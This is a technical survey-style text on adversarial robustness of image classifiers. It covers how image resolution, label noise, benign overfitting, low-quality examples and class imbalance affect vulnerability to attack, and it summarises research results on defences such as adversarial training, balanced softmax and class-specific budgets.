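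Copied pixels and grey borders are artificial, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Their three collections contained vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the right generator. At each size they attacked 16 models per collection, covering four architectures with and without defences. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool each model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the average squared change needed to fool the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on generated pictures.

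These factors overstate the drop because they compare squared changes. The typical change to a single value fell by a factor of about 2.4 on food and 4.8 on generated pictures. The total L2 length needed rose on food, from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. If the images had just been enlarged by copying pixels, though, the best classifier could have tolerated the same change per value at every size, so real high-resolution photographs did make these models easier to fool.

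It's unclear why networks become easier to fool per pixel as images get larger. Larger photographs contain fine detail that smaller ones lack, and some of that detail may be useful but non-robust. The attacker can also make finer changes. One of the four architectures resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, yet it still became easier to fool per pixel as the original images grew, so a larger number of network inputs can't be the whole explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't establish how much of the effect is due to geometry, the data and the design of the networks.

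*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the dimension of natural images with that of a model's "perceptual manifold" for a class, roughly the set of inputs that the model assigns to that class. Among both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Even for the most robust models, the dimension was about 250 by one measure and 150 by another, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images. So these models still accept inputs that vary in many ways that real images do not, which fits the idea of unused directions. However, the link between dimension and robust accuracy is a correlation, and some other effect of robust training could explain both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy.

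### Does removing dimensions help?

Deleting the unused inputs works if they are truly irrelevant, as in the example with 3,052 inputs that are always zero, where it removes the attack and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The natural extension to photographs is to project each image onto the main directions found by PCA and discard the rest. Xiong and colleagues list such methods among the practical ways to improve robustness, but warn that using fewer features can make the classes harder to tell apart. A direction in which the data hardly vary may still separate the classes well, so discarding it can reduce accuracy.

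Projection also leaves the attacker free to change the input in the directions it keeps. An attacker who knows about the projection can include it in the gradient calculation and look for changes that survive it. For example, a slight change in overall brightness would pass through a PCA projection almost unchanged. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres were already on the manifold, so projecting onto the manifold would not have removed them.

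Related defences have a poor record against attacks designed for them. Shafahi and colleagues report that other researchers broke defences that compressed the image, cleaned it with an autoencoder, or used a generative model to replace it with a similar realistic one. Researchers also broke a detector that flagged inputs with unusually high local intrinsic dimension.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared two defences of this type, JPEG compression and AI-based denoising, with adversarial training. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on the food photographs. Each result is converted to the typical change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, that fooled the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

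| Defence | 64 by 64 pixels | 400 by 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Denoising | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 4.53 | 1.92 |

Compression and denoising made little difference at either size, though compression slightly weakened the network at the larger one. Adversarial training increased the change needed to fool the network almost fivefold at the smaller size and almost sixfold at the larger.

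Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap. The attacked training images vary in every direction, including those in which ordinary images never vary. In the linear example, the 3,052 inputs would no longer be zero during training, so gradient descent would correct their weights.

Adversarial training also keeps whatever useful information the extra pixels contain. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared adversarial training at different resolutions on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into 12 classes. Networks trained on the full 256-by-256 images balanced accuracy and robustness much better than networks trained on smaller versions of them.

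## How do wrong labels and poor examples make a model easier to attack?

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Nakkiran's example of black and white squares showed that fitting wrong labels can make a network easy to fool. The harm is easy to miss because the network can still do well on ordinary test images.

### Fitting a wrong label exactly

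A large network has millions of parameters and often only tens of thousands of training examples, so many settings of the parameters give every example its assigned label. Standard training usually ends at one of these settings, where the model fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Researchers call this interpolation. Statisticians have traditionally warned against it, because a model that fits every error should do badly on new data. Large networks often do well anyway, which researchers call benign overfitting.

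Suppose one cat photograph among thousands in the training set is labeled "dog". The network can fit that label by classifying a small pocket around the image as "dog" and the surrounding region as "cat". New photographs almost never fall into the pocket, so accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes. But an attacker can alter any sufficiently similar cat photograph so that it falls into the pocket and the network classifies it as "dog".

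The harm from wrong labels depends on how many inputs an attacker can move into the pockets of wrong predictions around mislabelled examples. Suppose the data fall equally into 500 cells, each containing only one true class and small enough that the attacker can move any input in it to any other point in it. A training set of 50,000 examples puts about 100 in each cell. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, a cell has no wrong label with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of cells hold at least one mislabelled example, and an attacker can fool a model that fits every training label on every input in those cells. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 37%, even if the pockets are so small that its clean accuracy is 100%.

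With ten times as much data and the same noise rate, each cell has about 1,000 examples, and the chance that it has no wrong label falls to 0.004%. Robust accuracy is almost certainly zero. More data makes the interpolating model weaker because it adds wrong labels to the same number of cells. If the larger dataset had a noise rate of only 0.1%, it would contain 500 wrong labels, as the smaller one did, and about 63% of cells would again be vulnerable.

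Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove a general version of this argument. For k equally likely cells and a noise rate η, every cell contains a mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of training examples m satisfies

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{k}{\eta}\,\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

With 500 cells, 1% noise and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 460,000 examples. The result holds for any model that fits every training label exactly, whatever its design or training method. It does not apply to a model that doesn't fit the wrong labels, so the vulnerability comes from the combination of bad labels and exact fitting.

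### Wrong labels in trained networks

To test the argument, Sanyal and colleagues built a dataset by adding random pixel noise to copies of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels in a training set of 4,000 examples and trained a small network on it. When the pixel noise was slight, the examples were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With more pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted all of them, including those with wrong labels. At one setting, clean test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates while error under PGD jumped.

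In the network's internal representation, zeros that the attack made the network classify as "one" lay close to the training zeros mislabelled "one", as the pocket explanation predicts. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. There were few adversarial inputs by iteration 20, when the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples, and many more by iteration 160, when it had also fitted the wrong labels. On the full MNIST dataset, injected noise again raised error under attack much faster than ordinary test error.

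Real datasets contain wrong labels even when nobody adds them deliberately. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting the training images that robust networks misclassified. Standard networks had fitted these wrong labels, but networks trained adversarially or with TRADES, a variant that weights accuracy and stability under attack separately, had not. However, this method can only find wrong labels that the robust networks failed to fit, so it can't show how many others they did fit.

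In a controlled test, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A standard network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would be wrong, since a random label is correct one time in ten. Adversarial training therefore reduced the fitting of wrong labels, but the network must still have fitted about 7,000 of them.

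Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Their evidence comes from artificial two-dimensional data with no wrong labels, not from cleaning a real dataset and retraining on it. Standard networks trained on the artificial data learned simple boundaries that passed very close to many points. A classifier that gave each point the label of its nearest training example kept its boundary much farther from the points. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere data, which also had no wrong labels, support the same conclusion.

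Labels can also be correct but too coarse. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes, which are also grouped into broader ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the broad labels and another on the narrow labels, then added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The network trained on narrow labels made fewer errors at every attack strength they tried. They think the narrow labels helped it learn more meaningful features.

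### Does the argument hold for real images?

The theorem about cells assumes that the data fall into dense regions of a single class, which may not be true of photographs. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed this assumption. Their theorem starts with any closed and bounded region C of the input space, which contains a share μ(C) of the data. Let ρ be the attacker's budget and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C. If the number of training examples satisfies

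$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set can be fooled on at least a share μ(C)/4 of all inputs.

The proof begins by covering C with the N balls. Some of them may contain hardly any data, but Paleka and Sanyal show that a selection of the denser balls still contains much of the data. The chance that a given one of these has no mislabelled example is roughly

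$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\Big)^{\mu(C)\,m}$$

which shrinks exponentially as m grows. With enough examples, every selected ball very probably contains a mislabelled one. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so the attacker can reach the mislabelled example from anywhere in the ball.

N grows exponentially with the number of input values, so the theorem requires an unrealistic number of training examples. For MNIST with a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that it needs more than 10⁷⁸⁴. A tighter count of the balls gives about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still unrealistic. Yet networks trained on the ordinary MNIST training set already show the effect.

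No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, for which a robust interpolating classifier very probably exists even with 1.01ᵈ training examples, at any noise rate below 100%. For d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, that is about 19 trillion examples. The points are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region, and an attacker can move very few inputs into one of these regions.

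Real networks must therefore be making larger pockets than they need to. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a design and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. In their example, all the data lie on a horizontal line. One kind of classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line, which does little harm. Another fits it with a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head hangs just above. The other points below the head are still classified correctly, but a small upward push changes their label. The harm done by the same wrong labels therefore depends on the model.

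The effect of wrong labels also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people labelled each image and the majority decided. About 9% of the resulting CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained some networks on these labels until the networks fitted them exactly, and trained others on labels with the same proportion of random errors. Random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

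Their explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all images fall into 500 common cells and the other half into 50,000 rare ones. If 500 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong at random, an attacker can reach a mislabelled example from about 20% of inputs. If all 500 errors are on rare images, the figure is at most 0.5%, because each error affects a cell with only 0.001% of the data. In support of this, the images that people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had higher memorisation scores than average. This score measures how much worse a network does on an image when that image is missing from its training set, so a high score suggests the image is unusual.

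Random flips therefore represent ordinary labelling mistakes poorly, and experiments that inject them probably overstate the harm. Their effect is closer to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal prove that corrupting labels chosen by an attacker does little more harm than corrupting labels at random, if the random case is allowed twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more data.

### When benign overfitting stops being benign

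Linear models show more exactly how fitting noise can leave ordinary error small and still create a weakness. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied models that predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs and fit noisy training targets exactly. If the attacker can change the input by an L2 length of α, the average squared error under attack is at least

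$$R_{\text{std}}+\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta\|_2^2$$

and at most twice that. Here R_std is the ordinary error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, and θ̂ is the list of weights. As with the unused inputs described earlier, large weights do little harm on new data if the data hardly vary in those directions, but an attacker can exploit them.

For example, suppose one training target is too high by 1, and its input differs from all the others by 0.1 in some direction. The model can fit the error with a weight of 10 in that direction. The other inputs are close to zero along that direction, so their predictions barely change, but an attacker who moves any of them by 0.1 the same way shifts the prediction by 1.

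Hao and Zhang prove that, under the conditions for benign overfitting and with enough noise, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit. Without noise, the model that fits the training data exactly stays robust, so the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. They also prove that, under a further condition, no amount of L2 regularisation makes both errors small at once.

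Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extend the argument to every method that predicts a number and closely fits noisy targets, including deep networks. They find that more training data can make such a method easier to attack, which they call the "curse of sample size". In a simulation with one input variable, increasing the number of training examples from 80 to 300 raised the error under attack from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that interpolates, but cut it from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that smooths over the noise.

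They also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data (epochs), ordinary test error rose by 14%, while error under attack rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The rise was smaller when the network used all the available information about each car. That fits their theory, in which an attack must be about n^(−1/d) in size to do serious harm, for n examples and d inputs, ignoring constant factors. With 50,000 examples, that is 0.004 for two inputs but 0.996 for 3,072 inputs, almost the full range of a pixel. So this theory, like Paleka and Sanyal's, does not explain why wrong labels harm image classifiers when attacks are limited to 8/255.

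Fitting noisy labels exactly does not always make a model fragile. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible performance on both clean and moderately attacked inputs. This result is compatible with the argument about cells, which requires training examples so dense that most inputs have a mislabelled one within the attacker's reach.

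### Correctly labelled but poor examples

A photograph can have the right label and still be a poor example, because it is blurred, ambiguous or unlike the rest of its class. A training method can't easily distinguish a cat of a rare breed from a dog mislabelled "cat", since both differ from most images with that label. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend not to fit either kind of example. They think this partly explains why such networks are less accurate on clean images, because the test set also contains unusual examples with correct labels.

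In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) measured how much poor examples affect robustness. They scored each image's quality by the share of training epochs in which the network correctly classified an attacked version of it. Images ranked similarly across random starts, network designs and versions of adversarial training. Low-scoring images looked ambiguous, and after inspecting them, the researchers concluded that the images were not simply mislabelled.

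They then removed images from the training set, either lowest-scoring first or at random, and retrained from scratch. Removing random images quickly reduced robust accuracy. When they removed the lowest-scoring images first, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, removing only the worst images raised robust accuracy slightly. Because both methods removed the same number of images, the experiment separates the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

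Poor examples can also make a network look more robust than it is. As Dong and colleagues removed low-quality images, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank. GAIRAT, a version of adversarial training that emphasises such images, did better than ordinary adversarial training under 10-step PGD (59.51% accuracy compared with 52.07%) but worse under AutoAttack (32.34% compared with 48.12%).

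Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks got them wrong during training. They removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images before adversarial training:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
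| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hard images raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, as one would expect if networks mostly learn non-robust features from them. A second experiment also fits this explanation. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the easy images gave 39.56% robust accuracy and the hard ones gave 8.68%, which is worse than guessing.

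Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, and robust accuracy hardly changed. It fell when they randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest. Adversarial training appears to fit the hardest images by memorising them one at a time. With these images in its training set, the network could reach up to 100% accuracy on attacked versions of them, but without them it got 0%. The 0% is partly due to how Lee and colleagues chose the images, since they picked ones that networks fail on.

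"Poor" here means poor for adversarial training at a particular budget, since removing the hard images helped less at smaller budgets. Dong and colleagues found that under standard training, the lower-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave better clean accuracy than the higher-quality half. These experiments therefore show that some images limit what adversarial training can achieve, but not that the same images make a standard network vulnerable.

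### Robust overfitting

Poor examples do the most harm late in training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training improves performance on attacked training images but worsens it on attacked test images. In one CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a network stops classifying correctly under attack as this happens. The network still classifies the clean versions correctly, but smaller changes now fool it, probably because it has fitted noise in the training images.

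Low-quality images seem to be one cause of robust overfitting. When Dong and colleagues removed about 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the lowest-quality images, robust overfitting disappeared. Removing images at random did not have this effect. This is surprising because ordinary overfitting usually gets worse with less data. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with Dong's, since robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network began to fit the hard images.

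Adversarial training may also create label noise. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that this happens because an attacked image keeps the label of the original. The attack can make the image more ambiguous, so the correct label might now be "90% cat" while the training label is still "100% cat". By the paper's definition, doing this to every image is equivalent to at least 10% label noise, even though no single label looks wrong. The noise grows with the perturbation budget and is worse for images that were already ambiguous, which could explain why low-quality images matter so much.

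In one experiment, a network was trained in the standard way on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had been attacked once and then kept fixed. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the original images, or on images with much larger random noise, which doesn't push an image towards another class.

They then replaced the label of each attacked image with a mixture of the original label and the class probabilities from a network they had already trained adversarially. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

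| Labels for attacked images | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Mixture with fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Mixture tuned to reduce label noise | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The tuned mixture cut the loss from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25 with the same images and network design. This shows that the labels contribute to robust overfitting, but it doesn't prove that wrong labels are the reason. Softer labels also discourage overconfidence, regardless of how the attack has changed the image. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the label's weight to the other classes, raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the hard images did.

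## What does class imbalance do to a model's resistance to attack?

A dataset can have correct labels and clear examples but still contain far more examples of some classes than of others. Head classes have many training examples, and tail classes have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Real-world datasets tend to be long-tailed, with a few large classes and many small ones.

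CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of every class, so researchers make a long-tailed version by removing images. At the usual imbalance ratio of 50, each class is about 35% smaller than the one before it. The resulting training set has about 14,000 images, including all 5,000 airplanes but only 100 trucks. The test set stays balanced.

Standard training minimises the average error, and trucks make up only 0.7% of this average, so a network that never predicted "truck" would have only a slightly higher error. When an image could be either an airplane or a truck, "airplane" is usually more likely to be correct, so training moves the boundary between the two classes towards the trucks. Some trucks end up on the wrong side, which lowers clean accuracy. Many of the others are left close to the boundary, where an attacker needs only a small change to make the network misclassify them.

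Overall robust accuracy hides weakness on rare classes because it averages over all classes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that an attacker isn't bound by class frequencies and can deliberately target the rare classes. In security work, the attacker often has to. Fraudulent payments are much rarer than honest ones, and a fraudster only needs to disguise the fraudulent ones. Vulnerable code is also usually much rarer than secure code, as *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes. A detector that is very robust on the common, harmless class but fragile on the rare one fails where robustness matters, even if its average is high.

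### Two features and a ratio of five

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, calculate the exact effect of class imbalance for a simple dataset. The label y is +1 for the head class and −1 for the tail class, and the head class is r times as common. Each of the n features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant b, and returns the sign.

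All the features are equally informative and equally fragile, so the best classifier gives them equal weights, with or without an attacker. Only the constant b is left to choose. A positive b favours the head class. If the weights have an L2 length of 1, the best values are

$$b_{\text{std}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta},\qquad b_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,(\eta-\epsilon)}$$

for standard and adversarial training, where ε is an L-infinity budget smaller than η. Theorem 1 of the paper then gives the tail class's error rate under attack:

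$$\Phi\big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)+b_{\text{std}}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)+b_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Both error rates rise with the imbalance ratio. Since b_adv is larger than b_std whenever r is above 1, the tail class is less robust after adversarial training than after standard training.

Suppose there are two features, each averaging +1 for the head class and −1 for the tail class, so that their sum averages +2 for the head class and −2 for the tail class. If the classes were the same size, the boundary would be at a sum of 0. At an imbalance ratio of 5, standard training moves it to −0.80, and adversarial training moves it to −1.61. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can raise each feature of a tail input by that amount, which brings the average sum from −2 up to −1. The standard model still classifies an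 input with that sum correctly, but the adversarially trained model assigns it to the head class.

| Error rate under attack | Head class | Tail class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.1% | 44.5% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 3.3% | 66.7% | 13.8% |

Adversarial training lowered the overall error rate, as intended, but it did so by misclassifying most of the tail class. The attack pulls the two classes closer together, so the features become weaker evidence and the class frequencies count for more. On clean data, each unit of the sum changes the log-odds by 2, so shifting the boundary by 0.80 is enough to offset the head class's advantage of ln 5, or 1.61. On attacked data, each unit changes the log-odds by only 1, so the boundary has to move twice as far.

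Both boundaries are reasonable if the goal is the lowest average error. Moving the boundary back to 0 would give both classes an error rate of 24.0% under attack. This would be a large improvement for the tail class, but it would raise the overall error rate from 13.8% to 24.0%. Which boundary is better depends on whether attackers pick inputs at random or only from the tail class.

The example is unusually unfavorable to adversarial training. It has no especially fragile features for adversarial training to drop, so if the classes were equal in size, adversarial training would change nothing. Real images do have such features, so adversarial training may help the tail class by changing the features while harming that class by moving the boundary.

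### Long-tailed images

Cho and colleagues looked for the same effect in long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks, adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy than standard training over all ten classes, but lower robust accuracy on the tail class. This agrees with the theorem, though they used a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. At the usual budget, adversarial training could hardly do worse than standard training, because a standard network has no robust accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, measured 0.00% for a standard network on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

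At the usual perturbation budget, adversarial training barely helps the tail classes. Cho and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 29.30% accuracy under PGD over all classes, but 1.0% on trucks, a tail class. Its accuracy on unaltered trucks was 12.7%, so most of its errors on trucks would have occurred without an attack.

Class imbalance also skews the attacks generated during training. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) counted the labels a network gave to attacked images as it trained. The labels were spread evenly across classes on balanced CIFAR-10, but on the long-tailed version most were head classes, whatever the image showed. The network therefore sees few attacks that make it mistake an image for a truck, a tail class, and few examples of what separates trucks from other classes.

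Wu and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem, and they split robust accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{rob}}=A_{\text{nat}}-R_{\text{bdy}}$$

A_nat is clean accuracy, and R_bdy, the boundary error, is in effect the share of inputs that the model gets right until someone attacks them. The split matters because a model can gain clean accuracy and lose nearly all of the benefit to a larger boundary error. They combined adversarial training with more than a dozen techniques from ordinary long-tailed recognition, using a large residual network and an imbalance ratio of 50. Four of the results show the pattern:

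| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 34.18 |
| Showing tail images more often | 58.62% | 25.06% | 24.25% | 34.37 |
| Balanced softmax | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% | 43.91 |
| Rescaling the final weights by class size | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% | 45.61 |

Showing the network images from the rare classes more often, the obvious remedy, made it worse on every measure, probably because it memorised the few images it kept seeing. Balanced softmax, which changes the loss, raised clean accuracy by 12 points but robust accuracy by only 2.4, so most of the images it newly classified correctly were still misclassified under attack.

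The method in the last row gains no robustness under AutoAttack, although it looks like the best defence of the four under PGD alone. It divides each class's final-layer weights by a power of the class's size, which shrinks the scores. When the scores are all small, the class probabilities are nearly equal, and the PGD gradient then points in much the same direction for every image of a class. Twenty steps in a fixed direction are little better than one, so the method weakens the PGD attack but leaves the network about as easy to fool as before.

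Wu and colleagues' own method, RoBal, has a related weakness. It adds class-dependent margins to the loss and normalises the features and weights in the last layer, which again changes the scale of the scores. When Li and colleagues multiplied the scores by 10 while computing the attack, RoBal's accuracy under PGD dropped from 38.46% to 33.54%. Results for tail classes are particularly suspect because most papers report them only under PGD.

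### Imbalance or scarcity?

Trucks are at a disadvantage in the long-tailed dataset both because they have fewer images than other classes and because they have few images in total. A hundred images might be too few to train a robust truck detector, even if every other class also had a hundred.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adversarially training networks on three datasets: the full CIFAR-10, the long-tailed version, and a small balanced set with as many images in total as the long-tailed one. The network trained on the small balanced set did worse on every class than the one trained on the full set, so scarcity does harm even when the classes are balanced. On the long-tailed set, accuracy fell from head to tail on both clean and attacked images, but the head classes were more robust than in the networks trained on balanced sets. The number of images can't explain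 this for airplanes, because the full and long-tailed sets contain the same 5,000 airplane images. The network had become biased towards predicting "airplane", which made airplane images harder to attack successfully but left the other classes more vulnerable.

The comparison is less informative about the tail. A small balanced set of 14,000 images has 1,400 trucks, while the long-tailed set has only 100, so the poor results for trucks in the long-tailed set could come from either the class imbalance or the small number of truck images.

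An experiment by Cho and colleagues gives strong evidence that imbalance itself causes much of the rare classes' weakness to attack. They started with a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, then balanced it by repeating tail images and discarding head images, without adding any new ones. After adversarial training, accuracy under PGD on the ten rarest classes was 7.7% with the long-tailed set and 14.1% with the balanced set. Accuracy over all 100 classes fell from 17.31% to 14.94%, as one would expect after discarding so many images. The two networks also differed in batch size and length of training, so balancing may not explain the whole gain in the rare classes.

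Li and colleagues found it much easier to improve clean accuracy than robustness on long-tailed data, and they think the tail classes have too few examples for high robustness. If so, reweighting can recover the robustness lost to imbalance, but improving it further requires more tail images, real or synthetic.

### Changing the loss

Balanced softmax corrects the bias directly. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Balanced softmax multiplies each term by the number of training examples in its class, n, during training only:

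$$L_{\text{bal}}=-\log\frac{n_y^{\tau}\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}\,e^{z_j}}$$

The exponent τ sets the strength of the correction, and 1 is a common choice. With τ = 1, multiplying by n is the same as adding ln n to the score. If there are 5,000 airplanes and 100 trucks, this adds ln 50, or about 3.9 points, more to the airplane score than to the truck score. To classify a training image of a truck as "truck" with high probability, the network has to learn a truck score that exceeds the airplane score by well over 3.9. After training, the developer uses the scores without these additions, so the truck keeps that margin.

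In the two-feature example, balanced softmax would move the boundary back to 0 and cut the tail class's error under attack from 66.7% to 24.0%. The correction is exact because class frequencies affect only the boundary in that example. In a deep network, class frequencies also affect which features the network learns, and adding a constant to a score can't supply a feature the network never learned.

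Li and colleagues compared balanced softmax with three other losses designed for imbalanced data, using the same network and adversarial training for all four. Balanced softmax reached 31.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the others ranged from 27.00% to 28.26%. They then changed the attack used in training to produce more images that resemble tail classes, and added a penalty to separate tail features from the rest. Together, these changes raised accuracy only to 32.08%.

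### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues' remedy makes use of the balanced dataset without paying its full price in lost images. It has three steps:

1. Build a balanced set from the long-tailed one. At a ratio of 50, every class gets 2,500 images, so each of the 100 trucks appears about 25 times and half of the airplanes drop out.
2. Adversarially train a first network, the teacher, on this set for 30 epochs.
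3. Adversarially train a second network of the same design on the whole long-tailed set for 100 epochs, with the loss

$$L_{\text{bal}}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{KD}}\big(f(x'),f_T(x)\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, f is the second network and f_T is the teacher. The first term is balanced softmax. The second term, distillation, penalises the network when its output on the attacked image differs from the teacher's output on the clean one, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The second network trains on all the airplane images, but it is also trained to match a teacher that didn't learn to favour them.

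On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 10, the teacher had 14.1% accuracy under PGD on the ten rarest classes, balanced softmax alone had 12.4%, and the combination had 17.9%. This teacher was the weakest of the candidates over all classes but the most useful to learn from. The extra training needed for the teacher doesn't explain the gain, because Cho and colleagues doubled the training time of three competing methods and none improved noticeably.

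### Attacking the tail harder during training

Ordinary adversarial training sets the same limit on how much an attack can change each image. Zhang and colleagues set a larger limit for tail classes, which have few training examples, and a smaller one for head classes, which have many. If trucks are a tail class and airplanes a head class, the training attacks can change truck images more, so the network has to keep its decision boundary further from the trucks to classify the attacked images correctly.

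Let K_y be the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and let P(c) be the share of the training set that belongs to class c. The training budget for class y is

$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_c P(c)\sqrt{\ln K_c}}\;\epsilon$$

The setting α controls how unequal the budgets are, and the denominator keeps the average budget over all training images at ε. For long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.3, giving budgets of 5.6/255 for airplanes and about 12.9/255 for trucks. They also increased all the budgets from zero over the first 80% of training so that the attacked images would change less abruptly between epochs.

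The square root comes from a theorem about a model much like Cho and colleagues', in which the right pair of budgets puts the boundary exactly halfway between the classes. The two-feature example doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Even with no attack on the head class and a budget of 1 on the tail class, unequal budgets could balance the classes only up to a ratio of about 2.7. With ten such features, the limit is about 148. So the method can fully correct a large imbalance only when there is plenty of evidence to distinguish the classes.

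The experiments show moderate gains. The table gives a large residual network's accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255 on the rarest 80% of classes in CIFAR-10. The balanced softmax version was also trained on automatically distorted copies of the images.

| Training | Ratio 10, equal budgets | Ratio 10, class-specific | Ratio 100, equal budgets | Ratio 100, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 24.45% | 28.14% | 10.87% | 13.73% |
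| Balanced softmax | 39.86% | 44.43% | 26.39% | 32.28% |

The gains hold under AutoAttack as well as PGD, at least over all ten classes. At an imbalance ratio of 50, unequal budgets raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.15% to 27.49% for plain adversarial training and from 34.57% to 37.49% for balanced softmax. Unequal budgets work better combined with balanced softmax than in place of it.

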